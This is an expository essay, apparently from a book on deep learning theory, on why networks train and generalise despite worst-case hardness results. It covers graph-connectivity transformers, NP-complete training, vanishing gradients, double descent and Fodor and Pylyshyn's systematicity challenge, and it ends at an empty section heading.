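In random graphs, a learner can do well by counting edges without tracing any paths. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points, in which each pair had an 8% chance of an edge. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But they got almost no graphs entirely right when the graphs were made of two separate chains of ten points, or of two groups of ten in which every point is joined to all others in its group. Adding layers and changing other training settings did not help.

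A lack of expressive power does not explain the failure. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can, with the right weights, trace paths of up to 3^L edges, because each layer triples the distance covered. Two layers can therefore cover nine edges, the length of a chain of ten points.

The cause was the training data. Ye and colleagues showed that the weights of the simplified network split into two parts, one that traces paths and one that counts how many edges each point has. The network cannot trace a path between points more than nine edges apart, so when some training graphs contain such connected points, it can predict the connection only from edge counts. Training on these graphs strengthens that shortcut. When all the paths in a graph are short enough to trace, the shortcut mostly causes mistakes, because it also predicts connections between separate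 pieces of the graph, so training on such graphs weakens it.

They therefore removed every graph with a diameter above nine. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on the rest handled the two chains correctly and improved on the two fully joined groups. Leaving in a few graphs with too large a diameter did no harm, but removing too many graphs did. A one-layer network that had the capacity to trace three edges did not learn to do so from graphs with a diameter of at most two. More data of the original kind would have kept reinforcing the shortcut, so in this case the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

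Ma and Sojoudi obtained a similar result for depth-first search with written steps. They trained a two-layer network on a single small graph, repeatedly relabelling its points at random, and proved that the network learns to search every directed graph with the same number of points. In an experiment with 16 points, the network eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test positions from 300 random graphs. But they built the first layer by hand, chose the starting weights carefully and specially designed the training graph. They leave open whether ordinary training on varied graphs would lead to the same algorithm, and note that large trained models seem to search approximately, using rules of thumb.

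## Why can large networks be trained if training is intractable in theory?

Gradient descent fails to learn hidden parity, but few practical tasks resemble that problem. In the late 1980s, theorists found a difficulty that seemed to affect training in general. Stephen Judd studied the loading problem, which is to decide whether any setting of a given network's weights produces the right output for every training example. In *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning*, Judd (1988) proved that this problem is NP-complete and concluded that learning in networks "has no efficient general solution".

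Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but most theorists believe that no fast method exists for finding them. Such a method would also provide fast methods for many other famous problems, such as planning a travelling salesman's shortest route. A method is fast in this sense if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

According to Honavar (1992), in *Book Review*, Judd showed that loading remains NP-complete even if the network has to get only 67% of the examples right, or if there are only three examples. However, Judd's proof used large networks with irregular wiring, so it left open whether simple, regular networks were easier to train.

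### Three units are enough

Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* proves that training is NP-complete for a network with two hidden units and one output unit, all of them threshold units. The proof translates set splitting, a known NP-complete problem, into training examples. Set splitting is like seating guests at two tables without putting all the members of certain groups at the same table. It is easy if every group is a pair, but NP-complete if groups can be larger.

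Suppose the guests are Ann, Ben and Cal, and the groups to split are Ann and Ben, and Ben and Cal. The network has one input per guest. It must output yes for the empty input and for each listed group, and no for each guest alone. One valid plan puts Ann and Cal at the first table and Ben at the second. Each of the two hidden units stands for one table, with a weight of −1 for guests at that table and 3 for everyone else. A hidden unit is on if the weights of the guests in the input add up to more than −½, and the output is yes if both hidden units are on.

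| Guests in the example | Sum at first hidden unit | Sum at second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 (on) | 0 (on) | yes |
| Ann | −1 (off) | 3 (on) | no |
| Ben | 3 (on) | −1 (off) | no |
| Cal | −1 (off) | 3 (on) | no |
| Ann and Ben | 2 (on) | 2 (on) | yes |
| Ben and Cal | 2 (on) | 2 (on) | yes |

Conversely, any weights that fit the examples give a valid plan. Each guest alone must turn off at least one hidden unit, and that unit determines where the guest sits. Suppose Ann and Ben both turned off the same unit. That unit is on when nobody is there, so its threshold is below 0. Ann's and Ben's weights are each no higher than the threshold, so their sum is even lower. The unit is therefore also off for the two together, and the network gets that example wrong. The same argument works for larger groups.

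This assumes that the output unit requires both hidden units to be on. Blum and Rivest added three inputs and six examples that rule out the alternatives. With 100 guests, there are about 6 × 10^29 seating plans. An algorithm that could always train this tiny network quickly would also quickly find a valid plan whenever one existed.

The theorem therefore concerns finding weights that fit every example, in a network whose size is fixed in advance, when the examples are as difficult as possible. It does not show that typical examples are hard, or that a different network would be hard to train on the same examples.

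### More units can make the same examples easy

Blum and Rivest gave an example of how changing the network can make training easier. They showed that training a version of their network whose output unit computes XOR is also NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But a perceptron can fit any examples that this network can fit if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. This is because the two hidden units disagree when one's sum is above its threshold and the other's is below. Subtracting each threshold from its sum and multiplying the results then gives a negative number, and this product expands into a weighted sum of single inputs and products of pairs. For 100 inputs, the perceptron needs about 5,000 weights, which linear programming, a standard method, finds in polynomial time.

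Hornik and colleagues showed that one hidden unit per example is enough to fit any data. Suitable weights are then easy to find, because the main work is sorting a list. Random input weights give each example a different sum, and the examples are sorted by their sums. Every hidden unit uses these same weights but has its own threshold, set so that one more unit turns on at each successive example. The output weights can then raise or lower the answer by whatever amount the next example requires.

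Honavar saw that training becomes tractable if the network is not fixed in advance, but agreed with Judd that a network acting as a lookup table was uninteresting because it would not generalise. Honavar also objected that Judd's measure of difficulty ignored regularities in the data, such as similar inputs having similar outputs. Both points still matter because engineers can choose a network large enough for their data, and their data do not encode hard combinatorial problems.

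Adding hidden units makes a given set of examples easier to learn, but harder sets exist for the larger network. Blum and Rivest proved that training is NP-complete even with *n*² hidden units for *n* inputs, in networks whose output unit turns on only when all the hidden units are on.

### Local minima

Even when good weights are plentiful, gradient descent might stop in a local minimum before reaching them, as Minsky and Papert's 1988 doubts about hill-climbing suggested. Rumelhart and colleagues had found that adding a few connections usually solved the problem, but they had no general explanation for why.

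Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, proved that extra units can remove bad local minima in one kind of network. In this network, each hidden unit squares its weighted sum, there are at least twice as many hidden units as inputs, and the output weights are fixed, with enough positive and negative ones. Every local minimum is then as good as the best solution, whatever the training examples, and some direction leads downhill from any other flat point.

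Squaring makes this possible because the output becomes a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, as in Blum and Rivest's enlarged perceptron. The squared error forms a single bowl when plotted against the coefficients of those products. Gradient descent may get stuck if the network has too few hidden units to reach every combination of coefficients, but a large enough network can reach them all.

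Squaring units are rare in practice, so Soltanolkotabi and colleagues also ran experiments with softplus units, a smooth version of a common type of unit. Their networks had ten inputs and learned 100 examples labelled by a randomly chosen network. With 13 or more hidden units, every run reached the lowest possible training error. Thirteen units have 130 input weights, slightly more than the number of examples. This result agrees with what Rumelhart and colleagues had seen, but a perfect fit was certain to exist here because a network had produced the labels.

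### Proofs for very wide networks

In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018), Du, Poczós and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches zero training error in a network with one very wide hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The proof assumes that the starting weights are random, the steps are small enough, the labels are limited in size, and no input is a multiple of another.

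The proof tracks the network's answers to the training examples rather than its weights. Correcting one answer also changes the others, by an amount that depends on how similar the inputs are and how many hidden units are on for both. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, a third of the hidden units in a very wide network are on for both. Correcting the answer to one input then changes that answer in proportion to ½ and the other answer in proportion to ⅙.

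Suppose both answers are too low by 1 and the step size is 0.5. Each answer rises by 0.5 × (½ + ⅙) = ⅓, so a third of the error disappears. If one answer is too low by 1 and the other too high by 1, the two corrections partly cancel, and each step removes 0.5 × (½ − ⅙) = ⅙ of the remaining error. After 20 steps, about 2.6% of the original error is left. If the inputs were identical, the corrections would cancel completely, and the network could never learn to give them different answers. The assumption about parallel inputs excludes this case.

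This calculation works only if the proportions stay nearly constant during training, which they do if the network is wide enough. With a huge number of units, each one needs to change very little, so few of them switch between on and off for any given example. The network then behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, and its error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step.

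The proof requires the number of hidden units to grow as the sixth power of the number of examples, multiplied by other factors. The sixth power alone is 10^18 for 1,000 examples and about 3 × 10^36 for AlexNet's 1.2 million photographs, while AlexNet had 60 million parameters. Du and colleagues thought a more careful proof could reduce the required width. In their experiments with 1,000 random inputs and random labels, wider networks did learn faster, and their weights moved less.

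The near-linear behaviour is a more serious problem because it means the hidden units hardly learn anything. They roughly keep their random initial features, much like a perceptron's fixed detectors. By contrast, the symmetry detector of 1986 worked because training gave its hidden units the right pattern of weights. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, write that such arguments "do not reflect practice", since models built directly on the near-linear theory predict less accurately than the corresponding networks. Zhao likewise notes that such a theorem may explain why training converges at large width without explaining how networks learn features. The proof shows that NP-hardness and the lack of a bowl-shaped error surface need not stop gradient descent, but real networks probably succeed in a different way.

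### Vanishing gradients

Adding layers creates a difficulty that extra width does not remove. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a connection's weight and by the slope of the unit's response. The S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^−x) is never steeper than 0.25. If the weights are 1, the signal after ten layers is at most

0.25^10 ≈ 0.00000095

of its original size, or about one part in a million. The first layers therefore hardly learn at all.

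Larger weights do not reliably solve this. A weight of 4 would cancel the factor of 0.25, but large weights push units onto the flat parts of the curve. A unit that receives an input of 1 through a weight of 4 has a slope of only 0.018, so the combined factor is about 0.07. If the factors exceed 1, the signal grows instead. A factor of 2 at each layer multiplies it by 1,024 over ten layers, and such exploding gradients make training unstable.

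The problem first attracted attention in recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every time step, so processing a sequence of 100 symbols is like running a network with 100 layers. Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, explained that an early input usually has very little influence on the network's later state, so backpropagation fails to detect that the input mattered. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi analysed the same problem in 1994. The follow-up paper *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* traces it to a long product of matrices, one for each time step.

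Memory contributes to the difficulty of training. A network that stores information reliably must resist noise, so small changes in its state have to fade. Hochreiter, in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, pointed out that this resistance also makes information in the network's internal state fade over time. Raising the learning rate doesn't help, because it amplifies the influence of recent and early inputs equally.

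Hochreiter reported tests in which a network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence in order to predict the last:

| Training method or network | Delay in steps | Weights | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | 4 | 36 | up to 78% |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 10 | 144 | 0% |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 100 | 10,404 | 0% |
| LSTM | 100 | 10,504 | 100% |

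The ordinary networks still failed at the longer delays after more than five million training sequences, while the LSTM needed about 5,000. The LSTM, which Hochreiter developed with Jürgen Schmidhuber, has memory units that keep their old value and add new information to it. The error can pass back through this addition without shrinking. Other units, called gates, protect the memory from irrelevant inputs. On a harder task, LSTMs learned to bridge delays of 1,000 steps.

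### How designers kept the signal alive

Hardt and Recht attribute vanishing and exploding gradients to a network's design rather than to the training method. Engineers have changed network designs in several ways.

ReLUs have a slope of 1 when they are on, so unlike the S-shaped curve, they do not shrink the signal. But they pass nothing back when they are off, and the weights can still shrink or enlarge the signal.

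Careful initialisation chooses the starting weights so that the signal stays about the same size from layer to layer. Suppose each ReLU receives many inputs through random weights centred on zero, with a variance of one divided by the number of inputs. About half the units are off, so the average squared signal halves at each layer, and after ten layers the typical signal is 1/32 of its original size. Doubling the variance of the starting weights prevents this shrinkage. Training then changes the weights, so the signal may not stay steady.

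Normalisation readjusts the signal throughout training. It subtracts the mean of a group of values from each one and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which turns 101, 102 and 103 into about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Without this step, the shared value of about 100 would dominate the calculation and hide the differences the network needs to learn from.

Residual connections, which became widely used after 2015, add a block's input to its output. A block that computed f(*x*) now computes *x* + f(*x*), so its slope is 1 plus the slope of f. If f has a slope of 0.1, ten ordinary blocks reduce the signal to one ten-billionth, whereas ten residual blocks multiply it by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. If f has a slope of −0.1, ten residual blocks preserve about 35% of the signal. These connections let engineers train much deeper networks, and transformers use them together with normalisation.

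Residual connections can also make the search easier. Hardt and Recht describe a proof that, in simplified networks without nonlinear units, the gradient is zero only at the best solution as long as the weights inside each residual block stay small enough, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a worse one.

Exploding gradients had a simpler remedy, which was to change the training procedure. *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) proposed clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit.

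Size and design therefore solved different parts of the training problem. In the softplus experiments, adding units to the same kind of network was enough to avoid bad local minima. In Hochreiter's tests, an ordinary network and an LSTM had almost the same number of weights, but only the LSTM could learn across 100 steps. Making a badly designed network deeper weakens its gradients further, so deep networks needed better design before engineers could benefit from greater size.

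### Where training is still hard

The worst-case theorems still hold, and later ones are stronger. *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, by Abrahamsen and colleagues, proved that finding weights with a total error below a given limit is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Theorists expect this to be harder than any NP-complete problem. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is existsR-Complete*, by Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), extended the result to ordinary fully connected networks with two layers, even when they have only two inputs and two outputs. Less is known about how the difficulty changes with depth, since many of the proofs concern shallow networks.

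Engineers can usually avoid these results because they do not need the best possible weights for a particular small network. A limit from cryptography is harder to avoid. Under standard assumptions, threshold networks with a fixed number of layers can compute functions that look random to any efficient learner. A large network could memorise examples of such a function, but no feasible training method would let it predict new ones better than chance, whatever the network's size or design. Judd had argued that a network that cannot memorise its examples cannot generalise from them, but being able to memorise them does not guarantee that it will generalise.

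Theorists still lack a general account of why the data that engineers care about are so much easier to learn from. Zhao (2026) lists the success of gradient methods as a main question for deep learning theory, and treats the existing explanations as valid only under their own assumptions. The 2026 proofs about transformers and graphs describe the role of data more specifically, but each explains success on one well-defined task. Language models, by contrast, learn from text whose structure nobody can fully specify.

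## Why do networks with more parameters than examples still generalise?

Networks with more parameters than training examples often predict well, and theorists still disagree about why. Classical statistics gives a reason to distrust such networks. If a network could have fitted any labels, its success in fitting the real ones is no evidence that it has found the right rule. On this view, a network needs more examples than parameters, and preferably many more.

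### How many examples a network was supposed to need

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures a model's capacity to fit arbitrary labels. It is the size of the largest set of points that the model can label in every possible way. A single threshold unit with two inputs has a VC dimension of 3. By changing its weights, it can produce all eight yes-or-no labellings of three points that are not in a line, but it cannot produce all sixteen labellings for any set of four points. For instance, it cannot produce XOR on the corners of a square.

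A model's capacity depends on more than its number of parameters. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the family of curves sin(α*x*) has one parameter but an infinite VC dimension, because a curve that oscillates fast enough can match any labels on suitably placed points.

For threshold networks, though, VC dimension is closely related to the number of weights. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, proved that a network of *N* threshold units with *W* weights (including thresholds) has a VC dimension below 2*W* log₂(2.718*N*). They also proved that, for an acceptable error rate ε, any learning method that uses fewer than roughly *W*/ε examples will fail on some tasks that a network with one hidden layer could represent. They therefore suggested using about *W*/ε examples, or ten per weight for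 90% accuracy. Widrow had already suggested the same figure, and it seemed to work fairly well in practice.

A network with 20 inputs, ten hidden units and one output has 210 connections and 11 thresholds, so *W* is 221. Its VC dimension is between 200 and about 2,170, and by the rule of thumb, it needs 2,210 examples. Baum and Haussler could guarantee only that about 578,000 would be enough, if the network got 95% of them right in training. They had no doubt that this was an overestimate.

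Applied loosely to AlexNet, the rule would require 600 million photographs, 500 times as many as the network was trained on. AlexNet's ability to generalise from fewer doesn't contradict the theorem, which is a worst-case result, because recognising photographs need not be one of the worst cases.

### The bias-variance dilemma

A second form of the objection splits a model's error into two parts, bias and variance. If we train the same model on many different samples of data, bias is the distance between its average prediction and the right answer, and variance is how much its predictions differ from sample to sample. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance.

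If the right answer is 10, a flexible model trained separately on three samples might predict 4, 10 and 16. Its average is right, so it has no bias, but its variance is 24, which is also its total squared error. A more rigid model might predict 7, 8 and 9. Its bias is 2, which contributes 4 when squared, and its variance is 0.67, for a total of 4.67. The rigid model is more accurate here even though its average prediction is wrong.

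Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, argued that this trade-off severely limits neural networks. A network with few hidden units can represent little, so its bias is high. Adding units lowers the bias but raises the variance, because the network becomes more sensitive to the particular examples in its training set. Bias and variance can both go to zero if the network and the training set grow together, but Geman and colleagues thought this was no help in practice. For a task such as reading any handwritten character, in any style, size and lighting, they wrote that a "sufficiently large training set" exists only in theory. Faster computers would not fix this shortage of examples.

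The difficulty comes from what Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. A black-and-white image of just 16 by 16 pixels can take 2^256 forms, or about 10^77. Any training set covers only a negligible part of that space, so the network must extrapolate beyond its training examples for nearly every new image. Geman and colleagues concluded that designers must build the important generalisations into the network.

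They supported this with an experiment on handwritten digits. One method classified each digit by finding the stored examples most similar to it. When this method compared images point by point, it did about as well as a network trained by backpropagation. It did much better with a measure of similarity that ignored shifts and penalised small distortions only slightly. By choosing this measure, the designers supplied some of the knowledge that the network would otherwise have had to learn from examples.

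### Networks that memorised random labels

If good generalisation depended on limited capacity, a successful network should be unable to fit nonsense. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks without changing their settings. These are the results without any of the usual safeguards against overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the sample:

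| Network | Parameters | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | real | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy. The networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than real ones. They could also fit images of pure noise, and on ImageNet a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million images labelled at random from 1,000 categories.

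The experiment rules out any explanation that relies only on the network's size, design and training method, since these stayed the same when the labels changed. Any bound on the gap between training and test accuracy that depends only on these factors must allow for Inception's 90-point gap on random labels, so it cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points on real ones. This excludes both the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, the latter a direct measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels. It also excludes uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result and does not depend on the labels.

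Regularisation, the use of deliberate safeguards against overfitting, does not explain the result either. Two such safeguards, penalising large weights and training on randomly cropped copies of each image, together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network generalised well without them.

The table also supports part of what Geman and colleagues argued. The plain network had slightly more parameters than Inception and also fitted the training images perfectly, but got nearly half of the test images wrong. Convolution is built-in structure, and with 50,000 examples it made a difference of 33 percentage points. However, Geman and colleagues were wrong to expect that a network flexible enough to fit anything would have too much variance to be useful.

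### Double descent

Statistics textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped curve. It falls as a model grows and captures more of the pattern, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve to models larger than necessary to fit every training example.

In one experiment, Belkin and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 handwritten digits. The hidden units had fixed random weights, so training adjusted only the output weights. As they added hidden units, test error fell at first, then climbed to a peak at 10,000 units, where the network had just enough capacity to fit all the examples and did no better than guessing on new digits. With still more units, the error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent.

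A small example shows where the peak comes from. A model has two features, which are 1 and 1 on the first training example and 1 and 1.1 on the second, and the right answers are 0 and 1. The only weights that fit are −10 and 10. Changing the second feature by 0.1 changes the answer by 1, so a little noise ruins the prediction. If we add a third feature, which is 1 on the first example and −1 on the second, many sets of weights fit. The set with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.23, 0.26 and −0.49. With these weights, the same change in the second feature changes the answer by only 0.026. The extra parameter has made the model less sensitive, provided that training produces small weights.

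Extra parameters can also make fitted noise less harmful. Suppose a model has 10,000 features, each randomly +1 or −1 on every example, and one training label is too high by 1. The model can fit this error with weights of size 1/10,000, because their signs can be chosen so that all the features' contributions add up on that example. On any other example, the contributions have unrelated signs and mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.01, compared with 1 for a model with a single feature.

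Double descent also occurs outside modern networks. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces it to work from 1989 onwards, and Belkin and colleagues also found it in methods based on decision trees. It contradicts the assumption that variance must keep rising until it outweighs the reduction in bias, but it does not refute the division of error into bias and variance, which is a mathematical identity. Test error alone does not show how bias and variance each behave, as *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns, because the total can fall while variance is still rising.

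### Does gradient descent choose simple solutions?

When many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, gradient descent may determine which one training finds. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, whose inputs are 3 and 4 and whose right answer is 25. Weights of 0 and 6.25 would fit, as would infinitely many others. Gradient descent that starts from zero can only change the weights in proportion to the inputs, so it stops at weights of 3 and 4, the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues made this argument for linear models in general. Other theorists have found similar tendencies in particular kinds of networks trained in particular ways.

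This can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained by very different methods also generalise. The most extreme method is to guess weights at random until a set fits the training data. This is impractically slow for large networks, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites experiments in which networks found this way generalised about as well as those trained in the ordinary way.

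Madhow and Wang (2026) explain in *Deep lifts* how this is possible. They consider a large network of ReLUs with weights drawn at random from all those that fit the data, and assume that some much smaller network could explain the same data. The argument, which extends earlier work on networks with a limited set of possible weights, compares two quantities:

- A network that is wrong on 10% of inputs might fit the training data by luck. With 1,000 examples the chance of this is 0.9^1000, or about 2 in 10^46, and it keeps shrinking as examples are added.
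- A large network can contain a working copy of the small one. Suppose each layer has 1,000 units and the copy uses ten. Only the 10,000 weights leading into those ten units have to take particular values, mostly near zero so that the copy ignores its neighbours. The layer's other 990,000 weights can be almost anything.

The share of large networks that contain a copy of the small network is tiny, but it does not shrink as examples are added. With enough data, nearly all the large networks that fit the examples therefore generalise well. For ten such layers, the number of examples needed depends on about 100,000 weights instead of some nine million, multiplied by factors that include the small network's depth. Gradient descent may help in practice, but this explanation doesn't require it to favour simple solutions.

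Madhow and Wang also proved a version for data with some wrong labels. That guarantee weakens as the network gets wider, so it explains less about the very large networks engineers use.

### Wilson's case that older theory was enough

Wilson argues that none of this required a new theory of generalisation. A model that can represent almost anything can still have a soft preference for simple solutions. His example is a polynomial of high degree, trained with a penalty on each coefficient that increases with the power of *x*. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 on *x* and 32,768 on *x*^15. Points on a straight line then produce a straight line, although the model can represent countless other curves that pass through them. When the data are complicated, the model uses the higher powers, and it can even fit pure noise. In Wilson's tests, a penalised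 polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as an unpenalised one of degree 2 or 15, whatever the amount of data.

The theory he has in mind includes a bound that is decades old:

error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

*n* is the number of examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. *P* assigns each possible network a probability before anyone sees the data. If every network gets the same probability, the formula becomes the standard bound that depends only on how many networks there are, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains. *P* can instead favour simple networks, for instance by halving with each extra bit needed to store them. The bound then depends on how far the trained network can be compressed.

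With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and δ at 5%, the formula gives very different results:

| What has to be stored | Bits | Amount added to training error |
|---|---|---|
| Inception's weights, uncompressed | 53 million | over 1,900 points |
| 50,000 random labels | 166,000 | about 107 points |
| A network compressed to 1,000 bytes | 8,000 | about 24 points |

A bound on a network's error is useful only if it is below 100%. A network that has memorised random labels must contain the information in those labels, so it will almost never compress enough to give a useful bound. A network that has learned a real pattern may compress enough. The bound can therefore distinguish the two cases, which the VC dimension cannot. It can also be fairly tight. Wilson cites a 2022 result that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability.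 He adds that larger networks often compress better after training than smaller ones, which would help to explain the second descent.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling such solutions simple does not explain why they predict well. A network with a short description in one code can have a long one in another, so simplicity depends on the choice of code. The bound holds for any *P* chosen in advance, but it is tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under that *P*, and whether they are depends on the data.

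This objection seems right, but it does not refute Wilson's main point. His bounds show that good generalisation by huge networks is consistent with long-established statistics, and they can certify that a particular network will generalise once somebody has trained and compressed it. They do not explain why photographs of birds and trucks allow such compact solutions, or why training finds them. Training can fail to find a compact solution. In hidden parity, a list of the 50 relevant bits among 100 is a very short description, but gradient descent has no practical way of finding it.

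### What the data contribute

The remaining explanation is that natural data have structure that networks can exploit. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several versions of it. One is that the world is simple, which they think is too sweeping to explain much. Another is that people create some of the regularity when they choose categories, collect examples and put them in a standard form. This version fits curated collections such as CIFAR-10 better than text from the Internet, which nobody arranged for the purpose. A third is that the explanation differs from one field to another.

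The no-free-lunch theorems make some such assumption unavoidable. Suppose a task has three yes-or-no inputs, and so eight possible cases, and a learner has seen the answers to six. The other two cases can have four combinations of answers. If all four are equally likely, every learner gets one of the two right on average, whatever its design and however well it fits the first six. More generally, every learning method will probably do badly on some tasks, so no increase in scale can produce a network that learns everything well from limited data.

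The theorems do not show that networks must fail on the tasks people care about, which are far from a random selection. They also do not show that, as Geman and colleagues thought, the necessary preference must be rigid and designed by hand for each task.

The curse of dimensionality also remains for tasks with too little structure. If all that is known about a function is that it never changes faster than some fixed rate, Madhow and Wang's upper bound on the average error shrinks as *n*^(−1/(1 + 2*p*)), where *n* is the number of examples and *p* is the number of inputs. Halving this bound takes eight times as many examples with one input, and about two million times as many with ten. For a class of functions related to the one Barron studied, halving the bound on the squared error takes less than four times as many examples, whatever the number of inputs, if the network's width stays the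 same. Images have thousands of inputs, so networks could not learn to recognise them from a million examples unless the task had much more structure than smoothness alone.

### Why language models are a different case

Large language models often have fewer parameters than training tokens, as Wilson notes, and this was already true of GPT-3 and Chinchilla. Unless they memorise their training text, they also cannot fit it as perfectly as Inception fitted its labels, because the same words can continue in many ways.

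A model that sees each passage only once predicts it before training on it. Its training error is therefore close to its error on new text of the same kind, so there is no large gap between the two to explain. The remaining questions are how predicting text leads to so many other abilities, and how well those abilities carry over to inputs unlike the training data.

The same puzzle arises when engineers use a few thousand examples to adapt a language model that may have billions of parameters. The model's weights already contain a great deal of structure learned from other text, whereas Geman and colleagues had in mind a network that starts with none. They were right that a few thousand examples are not enough to learn a hard task from scratch, but they did not foresee that a network could get most of the necessary structure from earlier training.

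## Can neural networks combine known parts systematically?

A network can do well on new examples of a familiar kind and still fail when familiar parts appear in a new arrangement. People seldom have this problem with simple sentences. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John" without learning it separately. Systematicity is the fact that people who can think or understand one thing can also handle its structural variants. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used it to argue that connectionism could not be a theory of the mind.

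### The argument and its dilemma

Their argument has four steps:

- Human thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John saw Mary without also being able to think that Mary saw John.
- This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it. The explanation is that thoughts have parts, and that thinking responds to how the parts are arranged.
- Symbolic systems work this way by default, and networks do not.
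- Networks therefore leave systematicity unexplained, unless they carry out the operations of a symbolic system. In that case the symbolic system provides the explanation.

A symbolic system might represent the first sentence as SAW(john, mary). This takes a symbol for each person, a symbol for seeing, and a rule for combining them, which are also enough to write SAW(mary, john). Inference works in the same way, as Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) explain in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. If Ann introduced Bill to Claire, then someone introduced Bill to Claire. A rule that replaces a name with "someone" works for all three names. A network might instead represent the whole sentence as one pattern of activity, with no part that stands for Ann, and it could then learn one of these inferences without the others.

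Connectionist networks thus either fail to explain systematicity or merely implement a symbolic system. Fodor and Pylyshyn had "no principled objection" to the second option. But they thought the internal states of such a network would be "irrelevant for psychological theory", as Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*.

Under Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, a network that implements a symbolic system should pass a test of systematicity, so one successful network does not refute the argument. Woydt and colleagues think that a training method that reliably made networks systematic would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism, because nobody would have had to build in the symbolic system.

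### Are people systematic, and do symbols explain it?

Some critics replied that people are less systematic than the argument assumes. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that people often use rules of thumb, and that both people and language models judge the logic of an argument less well when it conflicts with what they know about the world. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that an ability can be systematic even if other things interfere with its use. For example, someone who had a bad experience with a man called Bill might react oddly to sentences about Bill. This answer is convincing for sentences like "John saw Mary", but less so for long, complicated ones, where it is hard to tell whether people have a rule but fail to apply it, or have no general rule.

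The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa identified a gap in the claim about symbolic systems, as Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*. A machine could have symbols for John, Mary, Jane and loving, and a program that lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the reverse of any of them, such as "Mary loves John". The sentences have parts, and their meanings depend on the parts and their order, yet the machine is not systematic. Structured representations are therefore not enough for systematicity unless the program also allows all the combinations.

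A defender of symbols could add the assumption that the mind's program lets anyone who can represent a sentence about John and Mary also represent it with the names swapped. Aizawa compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky, and Ptolemy had to add a special assumption to account for this. In Copernicus's system it follows from the arrangement of the orbits. A symbolic or network theory that merely assumes systematicity has the same weakness as Ptolemy's. Recursion, which lets rules apply to their own output, does not solve this problem. It may guarantee that a system able to represent a sentence can also represent its negation, but not that it can swap John and Mary.

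Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that a symbolic system with gaps needs an extra rule, such as one that sorts names into those that can come first and those that cannot. A system without gaps is simpler, so gaps would need a special reason. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on a preference for simplicity, and a trained network may also be biased towards simplicity.

### Binding words to roles with tensor products

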